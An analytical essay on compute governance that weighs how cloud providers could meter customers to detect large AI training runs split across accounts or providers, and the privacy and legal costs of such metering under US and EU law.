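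These thresholds are low. The algorithm counts the most a job could compute in theory, so about 130 H100s reserved for ninety days would reach *C*, and about 1,070 would reach *R* immediately. Some customers who exceed them will have nothing to hide, such as Marin, an open research project that publishes its code and training logs as it goes. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin began training a model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens in September. That takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which is well above *C* but only a fortieth of the legal threshold.

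The bandwidth threshold may cause more false alarms than the size threshold. A job counts as potential training if it crosses any one threshold, so a small job on the fastest network would qualify. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer needless inspections to a missed training run and think few companies can afford frontier training.

The second algorithm takes a customer's identifier and a list of that customer's current and planned jobs. For every interval of time, it gathers the jobs that might be training and adds up their operations in three ways:

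- jobs that run one after another
- jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, *D*
- combinations of the two

The provider then inspects the customer if any total reaches *C*, which is now the full legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time reaches *R*.

### Three claims, argued but not tested

Seferis and Fist argue that this method's classification works because masking can only add activity to a job. A developer can surround training with fake Internet traffic, but the training operations still have to take place. They also argue that sequential structuring fails, because cutting a run into stages doesn't change its speed, and that parallel structuring fails unless the parts can train almost independently, because otherwise they have to exchange large amounts of data.

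Seferis and Fist ran no training jobs and tested neither algorithm on a provider's records, so nobody knows how many split training runs the method would catch or how many honest customers it would flag.

Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier recognises training from chip readings, warn that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training from the provider that hosts it. That seems too strong for the first algorithm, which relies on job size, because disguising a job of 10^25 operations doesn't make it smaller. But a large chatbot service is just as big, so the provider would need a reliable classifier to rule out jobs that aren't training, and disguises make that harder.

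### Without a customer identifier

In a pseudonymous scheme, the provider can give the second algorithm account labels instead of a customer's identifier. How much this matters depends on how the developer split the run.

Sequential structuring is still easy to detect. Suppose a developer uses 32,500 H100s for a run of 10^26 operations and opens a new account for each stage. Those chips can perform 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, about thirty times *R*, so the provider can detect every stage, however short, without knowing that the stages belong together. If the developer stays below *R* by using about 1,070 chips, the run will take seven and a half years at 40% utilisation.

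Parallel structuring is much harder to detect. If the developer divides the same chips equally among forty accounts running in parallel, each account has about 812 chips and stays below *R*. Each account's total compute over ninety days is above 10^24, so the first algorithm marks it as potentially training, but the total is far below 10^26. Detecting the full run requires adding up the compute of the forty accounts.

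A provider can link its own accounts by the traffic between them instead of by the identifier. It runs the network, so it can count the bytes that pass between two accounts even if it can't read them. It could treat accounts that exchange more than *D* as one party and add up their compute, without learning who the party is.

Transfers of model weights, the file that contains all of a model's parameters, can also suggest that two accounts are linked. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. This is a realistic size. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about this size on shared public machines in Europe. If one account uploads 2 TB and another downloads 2 TB an hour later and starts a large job, the accounts are probably linked.

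Both clues can make unrelated accounts look connected. Two universities that download the same public model will transfer files of exactly the same size. A popular storage service exchanges data with thousands of accounts, and a provider that linked all of them through it would wrongly treat them as one customer. The obvious remedy is to ignore such services when linking accounts.

But a divided training run may have its own hub. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that trains a model in separate groups of chips that normally don't communicate with each other. Each group sends its progress to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors without accelerators. Seferis and Fist's second algorithm, as written, measures the data that training jobs exchange with each other, so it would usually find none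 here. The provider would have to notice that forty accounts with many accelerators all exchange data with the same small machine.

### Adding up across providers

A developer who uses several providers avoids most of this because each provider's records cover only its own machines, as Ansari notes. A provider may see that an account is sending data to a rival's network, but not which of the rival's accounts receives it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) thought that data volumes and network addresses might reveal parallel structuring, but that detecting it would be difficult unless providers shared information.

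There may also be more providers to bring together than Seferis and Fist assumed. Fewer than ten providers may be able to host an entire frontier run, but many more can rent out 812 chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that a ban on large training runs would push violators towards using many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

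The simplest solution is to give each customer a pseudonym that every provider recognises. An anonymous credential could supply it. Suppose three providers report 4 × 10^25, 3.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations for the same pseudonym. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

The providers could also calculate the total without showing each other their figures. The first picks a secret random number, say 731, adds its 40 and passes on 771. The second adds 35 and passes on 806. The third adds 30 and returns 836 to the first, which subtracts 731 and gets 105. Neither of the other two can work out anyone else's figure alone, but the first and third could together find the second's by subtracting 771 from 806.

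This kind of joint computation hides the amounts, but the providers still have to know which amounts to add. Without a common label, they would have to match accounts by traffic. If one provider recorded 2 TB leaving for a rival's network at two o'clock, and the rival recorded 2 TB arriving at an account at the same time, the two records probably describe the same transfer. Cryptographers have methods for finding the entries that two private lists share without revealing the rest, but nobody seems to have tried them on compute records. These methods work best when entries match exactly, and two providers' measurements of the same transfer often won't. If the data went through a server somewhere else, there might be no matching entries.

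A shared pseudonym therefore looks far more practical, as long as each party can get only one.

### How much data a divided run has to send

Linking accounts by traffic works only if the parts of a run have to exchange enough data for someone to notice. In ordinary training they exchange a great deal. *Agora* (2026), which describes a method for training over the Internet, explains that every copy of the model starts each step with identical parameters. The copies process different data, share the changes they have calculated and all apply the same update. For a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, each copy would have to send 2 TB per step, or 1.6 terabits per second, which no one could hide on a public network.

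Low-communication training lets each copy work alone for many steps before it shares anything. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google published in 2023. If *M* copies start from the same parameters, θ_old, and copy *m* reaches θ_*m* after its own steps, they calculate the average change,

Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum of (θ_old − θ_*m*) over all the copies,

and use it to update the shared model. All copies then continue from the new version. If the copies also keep training while the data travels, the network stops holding them back once the interval is long enough, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

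Suppose the trillion-parameter model synchronises every 500 steps. Each copy then sends 2 TB every 5,000 seconds:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

It receives about as much in return. Over ninety days, each copy sends about 3.1 petabytes (3,100 TB).

A provider would certainly notice 3.2 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of traffic, but might not find it unusual. A video service that sends 5 megabits per second (Mb/s) to each viewer reaches that rate with only 640 viewers. The same traffic would look suspicious if the customer claimed to run a text chatbot, because sending a million words a second takes only around 50 Mb/s.

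Seferis and Fist recommended basing *D* on the size of a frontier model times the number of updates, then lowering it by a "few orders of magnitude". In this example, ordinary training would send about 1.6 million TB in ninety days. The low-communication run exceeds *D* if *D* is a thousandth of that, or 1,600 TB, but not if it is a hundredth. Developers can also compress what they send. Using four bits for each number instead of sixteen cuts the total to about 780 TB, which is below both limits. To catch the compressed run, *D* would have to be perhaps a ten-thousandth of the traffic of ordinary training. That limit averages 160 Mb/s, and plenty of honest customers send more.

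Splitting a run among more accounts makes each account's traffic look more unusual for the amount of computing it does, which helps the provider. Each account does less computing but still has to send updates for the whole model. With forty accounts, each would have a fortieth of the chips but still generate the full 3.2 Gb/s of traffic.

Memory limits how small each part of a split training run can be. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s. An account limited to eight chips could not hold a copy. Developers can split one copy across distant machines, but this needs different methods, and published tests have used much smaller models.

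Scher and Thiergart suggested using traffic to prevent large runs as well as to detect them. They would let a group of chips, for example 128, communicate freely with each other but limit the group's outside connection to a speed that allows text inference but is too slow for training. A cloud provider could apply a similar limit to every account without identifying customers. At 100 Mb/s, sending 2 TB takes 44 hours, the time of about 16,000 ten-second training steps. With four-bit compression, it still takes about 4,000 steps. Customers who handle video or large scientific datasets would need exceptions, and a developer might try to qualify for one.

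### What low-communication training had achieved by late 2026

Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication training would threaten their method, because researchers had tried it only on models of up to a billion parameters, using four servers of eight GPUs each. Later projects have used it at a much larger scale.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model whose contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for seven. 0G Labs (2026), a company that promotes decentralised AI, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1 Gb/s connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a training run that anyone could join over ordinary internet links, and finds the model broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. Fair Observer's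 *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, mentions a run by the company Pluralis on thousands of GPUs, some of them in gaming computers.

Google's work is the most relevant to a developer with accounts in several data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection |
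|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Several continents | Ordinary Internet |
| 0G Labs, July 2025 | 107 billion | Separate clusters | 1 Gb/s |
| Covenant-72B, reported March 2026 | 72 billion | About 70 contributors | Ordinary Internet |
| Google, reported April 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gb/s |
| Pluralis, June 2026 | 8 billion | Thousands of mixed GPUs | Outside corporate data centres |

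In a simulation with eight data centres, Google's method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. The resulting models performed about equally well, averaging 64.1% and 64.4% on the same tests. Douillard and colleagues compared the two methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that dividing the training into eight parts did not consistently make the models worse.

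In November, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which each copy of the model exchanges a small selection of its parameters directly with a changing group of other copies, so the copies never have to synchronise all together. The method produced better models with less communication than the earlier methods of this type it was tested against.

These runs are further from the frontier than their parameter counts suggest. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest Internet runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest conventional models. The largest active network performed 9 × 10^17 operations per second and would take three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. The scale of these projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier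 training, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. It expected them to run short of chips before bandwidth.

That forecast concerns volunteers and small companies that pool spare machines, which Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training. They distinguish it from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites. The forecast is therefore less reassuring about a wealthy developer that rents 32,500 H100s through forty accounts. That developer already has the chips and only needs distributed training to work at that scale, which Epoch AI thought it probably would.

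The extra cost of splitting a run may be a better safeguard. Epoch AI calculated from earlier experiments that training with eight copies of the model instead of one took 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. If that trend continued, forty copies would take about twice as much compute as one, adding about $140 million to a $140 million run. Google's results suggest that the penalty may be smaller, but nobody has published a comparison for a frontier model.

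### Whether the traffic would still stand out

The third claim holds in a weaker form. None of these methods eliminates communication, and at a trillion parameters even a compressed exchange takes hundreds of megabits per second for each part of the run, which a provider can measure if it looks for it. Seferis and Fist named one case in which this traffic could almost disappear. Some models consist of many specialised components, called experts, which a developer might train separately and join at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist knew of no frontier model made this way.

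Their other reasons for confidence are weaker now. They expected the exchanges to come at regular intervals and so form a recognisable pattern. INTELLECT-1's did, but Google's system divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, which produces a steady flow instead of a burst every half-hour. Kryś and colleagues also thought that developers could probably mask the pattern.

Seferis and Fist also considered it suspicious for a training job to exchange any data with the outside world, since developers normally kept a run in one place, which large developers no longer do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling available at a single site, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are building networks to join data centres in different regions. Nvidia trained a model with 340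 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. Heavy traffic between accelerator sites may soon be routine.

Legal definitions that depend on fast connections have a similar weakness. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied only if the machines were also connected at more than 100 Gb/s, as Ansari notes. Sites joined by Google's 2 to 5 Gb/s links would not have counted as one cluster, even while training the same model.

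A provider can use traffic to choose which accounts to question, but it can't safely assume that accounts with little traffic are unrelated. This would work best for accounts on its own network whose traffic doesn't fit the work they declare.

### When there is no large run to find

Some dangerous uses of compute don't involve a large training run. Seferis and Fist point out that anyone can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. They also cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and an unchanged threshold would miss it.

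Developers also improve finished models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. This work is easy to divide between distant machines. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. The generating machines were doing inference, and only needed to download a new version of the model occasionally and send back text. A provider that hosted a few of them would see small inference jobs.

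Inference alone may also matter. Suppose someone rents eight H100s through each of 1,000 accounts and runs copies of an open-weight model to search for weaknesses in other people's computers. At 40% utilisation, the accounts perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, or 2.5 × 10^22 each, and the copies don't need to exchange anything. The first algorithm would correctly classify all of these jobs as non-training. The provider could limit the total only with an allowance that covered inference and applied to all the customer's accounts combined.

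## What the meter reveals about the customer

To detect a training run divided among forty accounts, a provider has to record how many bytes pass between accounts, how large each transfer is and when each job starts. It collects the same records on every honest customer. A customer may want to hide its identity, what it computes, and how much it computes and when. A pseudonym hides only the customer's identity, and only as long as the other information doesn't reveal it.

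### What the readings disclose

A meter is built to show how much a customer computes and when. A rival who saw a bill for 32,500 H100s from March to May would have reason to expect a large new model in the summer, and a three-day gap in April would suggest that the run had failed and restarted. A chatbot company's hourly compute use roughly follows the number of people talking to its product, which competitors would like to know.

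The readings also reveal something about what the customer is computing. The nine chip counters in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier don't touch code, training data or model weights, so they call the counters privacy-preserving. But the classifier is meant to detect whether a customer is training a model, which some customers would consider a secret. More detailed counters reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, though it makes the work take at least thirteen times as long.

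A provider can learn a surprising amount by simple arithmetic. Suppose it sees several accounts exchanging files of 2 TB. At two bytes per parameter, the model probably has about a trillion parameters. If the accounts' chip-hours add up to 10^26 operations, then at six operations per parameter per token the developer used

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. The provider has now estimated two figures that many developers keep secret, without opening a file. Compressed transfers would spoil the first estimate, and a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would spoil the second.

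A faster meter can expose the structure of the model. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues used a sensor costing about $3 to measure the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and worked out from it how a neural network was built. A network processes data in a series of steps called layers, and each kind of layer left a recognisable signal as the chip ran it.

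A layer usually takes a few milliseconds or less to run, so counters read once a second are too slow to detect it. But the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested takes ten million readings a second, which may well be fast enough. A regulator who installed thousands of these probes could collect recordings that reveal customers' designs. The probe could instead process its readings internally and send out only a classification, such as "training", but customers would have to trust whoever built it.

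### How many customers fit the description

An observer can often identify a pseudonymous customer by ruling out everyone else. The anonymity set is the group of customers who still fit what the observer knows. A pseudonym protects a customer fairly well in a set of 500 but not at all in a set of one.

The facts of the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) show how quickly such a set can shrink. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had Google search its records for phones that had been near the bank. Google first supplied locations for nineteen accounts, without names, according to National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026). The police chose nine of the accounts and obtained two hours of movements for each. They then asked Google to name the holders of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

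Cloud customers are easier to tell apart because they differ so much in size. The table shows three customers of a hypothetical provider with 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, each belonging to a different party. In this example, customers of each size are spread evenly over twelve starting months, four regions and ten countries of payment.

| What the observer knows | Customers who fit: 8 chips | 800 chips | 32,500 chips |
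|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rough number of chips | 6,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Also the month the work began | 500 | 3 | 1 |
| Also the region of the data centre | 125 | 1 | 1 |
| Also the country of the bank that paid | 12 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the observer can single out each of the two larger customers without a KYC check or payment data. The smallest customer is still indistinguishable from about a dozen others, although the observer could probably single it out too with a few more facts.

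Outside information makes the largest customers easier to identify. Few organisations can spend $140 million on one training run, and those that can tend to announce the resulting model. They probably also negotiated the price with the provider's sales staff. Heim and colleagues' plan covers only a small set of customers, with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. They count this as an advantage because it keeps the burden on everyone else low, but it also means that a regulator could list most of the candidates from memory.

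At frontier scale, a pseudonym is unlikely to hide a customer from its own provider. It might still hide the customer from a rival or a foreign government that sees only the pseudonym and a rough compute total. Students and small start-ups have a much better chance of staying unknown, even to the provider, but a limit on frontier training would rarely affect them.

### Blurred reports and hidden sums

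A provider can report less than it knows, for example by telling a regulator once a quarter only whether each account's total is below 10^25 operations, between 10^25 and 10^26, or higher. This hides start dates and failed runs, but a ninety-day run could be over before the report arrives. Quarterly reports are also too infrequent to enforce a cap on chips held at one time, which requires up-to-date figures. The top band may contain only one or two customers, so withholding their exact totals hardly protects them.

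Random noise can protect people in published statistics. The usual method, differential privacy, adds noise with a typical size of

largest possible contribution of one customer ÷ ε,

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose 1,000 small customers use 5 × 10^24 operations between them and none uses more than 10^22. With ε set at 1, the noise is typically about 10^22, so the published total is off by only 0.2%. If one frontier developer with 10^26 operations joins them, hiding it takes noise of about 10^26, nearly as large as the new total. The published figure is then almost useless.

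Noise is also unsuitable for enforcing a limit. If the provider added noise to each customer's total, it would stop some customers who were under the limit and miss others who were over it.

Secure aggregation lets several parties calculate a sum without revealing their separate figures. In one method, each pair of providers shares a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. This protects the figures better than passing a running total from provider to provider.

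Suppose providers A, B and C have recorded 40, 35 and 30 units. A and B share the secret number 500, A and C share 210, and B and C share 90. A reports 40 + 500 + 210 = 750, B reports 35 − 500 + 90 = −375, and C reports 30 − 210 − 90 = −270. The reports add up to 105, the true total, because one provider adds each secret number and another subtracts it. With five providers, four would have to work together to find the fifth's figure.

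An exact total for the whole market can still reveal a customer's activity. If the total falls by 1.1 × 10^24 operations a day just after a company finishes a run, anyone who sees the daily totals learns how big the run was. The method also doesn't check the figures providers report, so a provider with its own AI laboratory could report too little and nobody would notice.

### Sealing the meter inside the chip

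Another option is to give all the data to a program running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a chip that makes confidential computing possible. The program could add detailed readings to a customer's total and release only whether that total is under or over the limit.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how much a TEE can hide. Many designs encrypt data before it leaves the processor for main memory, so the software that manages the machine can read only the encrypted version. Attestation shows a customer or regulator that the chip has loaded the agreed program.

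The host can still see a program's pattern of memory use. A TEE also can't stop a badly written program from sending its data elsewhere, so somebody trustworthy has to read the code. Frontier models don't fit in a single TEE. TEE support is also less mature on GPUs, although the H100 can encrypt its link to the main processor. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is auditing the hardware. Attestation signatures lead back to the chip's manufacturer, so everyone has to trust that the manufacturer built what it described.

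Companies may solve some of these problems for commercial reasons. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted execution environments in AI products to convince users that the companies can't read their messages. The purely mathematical alternative, a proof that a certain model produced a certain output, slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

A TEE protects the customer's code and data, but even if it works perfectly, the provider can still see how many chips the customer rents, when they are busy and how much power they draw. A TEE therefore does little to prevent the kind of identification shown in the table.

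### Lessons from road tolls

A road toll that varies with the road and the time of day depends on where and when each person drives. Three designs let the authorities charge such a toll without receiving a record of every journey: VPriv (Raluca Ada Popa, Hari Balakrishnan and Andrew Blumberg, 2009), PrETP (Josep Balasch and colleagues, 2010) and Milo (Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2011).

In PrETP, a device in the car works out the toll for each stretch of road and sends the authority a commitment to it. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, because the authority can't read what is inside and the driver can't change it later. It can take the same form as the hidden number in Anonymous Credit Tokens:

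commitment = price × *P* + random number × *Q*.

Commitments of this kind can be added together. If a driver owes 120, 40 and 300 cents for three stretches, the sum of the three commitments is a commitment to 460. The driver reveals the 460 and the sum of the three random numbers, and the authority checks them against the summed commitment. The authority learns the total but none of the separate prices. The device also proves that each price comes from the official list, so a driver can't include a negative one. In VPriv, by contrast, the car uploads its positions under random tags, and only the driver can show which tags belong together.

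Neither calculation can detect a driver who switches the device off, so the authority photographs number plates at random places and times, and each driver in a photograph has to produce the matching entry. But the request revealed where the camera had been, and if enough drivers shared this information, they could pay only on roads with cameras. Milo fixes this by letting the authority check an entry without revealing which place it is checking.

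In 2011, Alfredo Rial and George Danezis described a similar system for smart electricity meters, whose frequent readings can show when a family gets up or goes on holiday. The meter signs its readings, the household's own computer calculates the bill, and the electricity company receives the total with a proof that it is correct.

Nobody seems to have built private billing for compute, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A provider always knows which accounts used its machines, so private billing would mainly keep a customer's records from a regulator and from other providers. The customer would keep a ledger of its jobs at every provider and, each day, send the regulator a cryptographic commitment to each entry. At the end of the quarter, it would prove that its total was below the limit.

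For a spot check, an inspector would pick a chip and a minute at random and note which account was using the chip and how hard it was working. The account's owner would have to open the ledger entry for that time, and the two records would have to agree. If a customer leaves a share *f* of its chip-hours out of its ledger, the chance that *n* random checks on its chips catch it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

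If a tenth of the chip-hours are missing, 44 checks have a 99% chance of finding a gap. If the inspector makes 1,000 checks in a data centre with 40,000 chips, a customer with 812 chips can expect about twenty of them, enough for an 88% chance of catching the same omission. A customer with eight chips would be checked about once in every five rounds of 1,000 checks. The checks therefore fall mostly on large customers without anyone picking them out.

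Number plates make spot checks much easier on the road because each one leads to a registered owner. But in the cloud, a developer could pass every check by splitting its compute use among forty front companies, each with an accurate ledger and a total under the limit.

### What American law lets a government demand

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, looks at which of these records the US government could force a provider to hand over. The First Amendment restricts laws that make people say things, but Lu explains that under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a government may require a company to disclose commercial information that is factual and uncontroversial, as long as this isn't unduly burdensome. Lu thinks the time of a training run and the amount of compute it used would probably qualify.

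A duty to judge the customer is more legally doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to guess what a model was for and decide what counts as malicious before reporting a foreign customer. Lu argues that such a report may not be purely factual, in which case courts would examine the law more strictly.

Classifying a workload involves some judgement. A provider can report as fact that account 4471 used 70 million chip-hours, but has to infer that the account was probably training a model. A government could avoid relying on the provider's judgement by asking for the raw readings, but these reveal more about the customer than the classification does.

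Lu's most serious objection is to back doors, which are deliberate ways around encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a provider ordered to inspect a customer's data might first have to write software to defeat its own protection. Lu considers this compelled speech. Courts have treated some encryption code as expression, and the providers have publicly promised customers privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

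A more recent federal appeals ruling weakens this argument. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printing guns, holds that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A decryption tool that runs only on a provider's own servers would seem to fail that test. Lu answers that a provider's encryption also expresses its views on privacy, so making the provider undermine that encryption would force the company to contradict itself.

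The ruling doesn't settle the question for cloud providers. New Jersey had restricted the distribution of code, whereas a back-door law would force a company to write code. The Third Circuit also dismissed the case because the complaint didn't explain what the files expressed. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), on licences for AI models, accepts that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or their outputs to some degree but concludes that this doesn't rule out regulation.

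A meter that counts chip-hours doesn't need a back door, so it could still be viable even if Lu is right. But Lu also points out that the figures easiest to demand may be poor indicators of how dangerous a model is.

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, could protect some readings. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose this protection for information they give to a business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu concluded in 2025 that usage logs probably fall under this rule but that encrypted files don't.

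*Chatrie* has since narrowed the doctrine. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's locations from Google, even though the records covered only a short period. It considered location history far more revealing than telephone numbers or bank records, and found that users don't share it in the normal sense. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read this as a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it.

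By that test, a record of chip-hours is probably still unprotected, since it resembles a bank record and the provider needs it to bill the customer. Detailed power readings are a harder case, especially if they could expose a model's structure. The justices disagreed about how far their reasoning extends beyond location data, according to Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud*.

The wording of a monitoring law may matter as much as the kind of data it covers. Lu compares such laws with cases about images of child abuse, in which several appeals courts held that a company that chooses to search its own service isn't acting for the government, even if the law makes it report what it finds. A law that required providers to run a workload classifier might turn them into government agents and make the classification a search, a risk that would be lower if the law only required them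 to report figures they already keep.

### Pseudonyms under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people rather than companies, so most of what a meter records about a large laboratory falls outside it. But it does cover the account of a researcher working alone, or a log that shows which employee started a job and when.

Pseudonymous records, which use a label instead of a person's name, are still personal data under the GDPR if someone can reasonably connect them to that person using other information, such as a list of labels and names. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether such records are personal data can depend on who holds them. The same file may be personal data for the organisation that has the list, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

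A cloud provider that has payment details and network addresses usually holds personal data, whatever it calls the account. A regulator that received only labels and totals might not hold any, as long as many customers fit each description. If a total pointed to one self-employed researcher, the regulator would probably have to treat it as personal data too.

When the GDPR applies, the provider needs a legal ground for collecting the readings. It can collect only what the purpose requires and must delete or anonymise them once it no longer needs them. The provider would find it hard to justify keeping a year of second-by-second readings on an account with eight chips, since the bill alone shows that the account is far too small for a frontier training run.

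### Old records and new uses

A government or company may later find other uses for records collected to limit training. The January 2024 proposal would have required American providers to keep foreign customers' payment sources, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses for at least two years after an account closed or its owner last used it. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes Rule On IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* reports that outsiders could have seen the verification records only for "lawful purposes". Those might include a tax investigation or a lawsuit by a competitor. Even if outsiders had no access, the provider's own AI division could still study how a rival's training was going.

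Pseudonymous records are less useful for such purposes at first, but one later clue can identify years of them. Suppose a start-up uses the same label for three years and then publishes a paper saying it trained a model on 800 chips in June. Anyone with the provider's log can probably find the account and see every earlier failed run and quiet month. If the start-up had paid with unlinkable credits from a new account each time, the paper would have exposed only one job. But the provider would then lack the history it needs to notice a run divided into stages.

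Deleting detailed readings early is a reasonable compromise. A provider could keep them for thirty days, in case a customer disputes a false alarm, and after that keep only daily totals. An auditor who became suspicious six months later could still check how much compute an account had used, but would have much less evidence of what the compute was used for.

Google now stores location history, the kind of record that led police to Chatrie, on users' own devices. According to Laperruque and Ringrose, it therefore has nothing to give police who ask who was near a crime scene. Private billing would similarly leave a regulator without records it might otherwise hold. The cloud provider can't go as far as Google, because it needs to know which account used which chips to charge for them.
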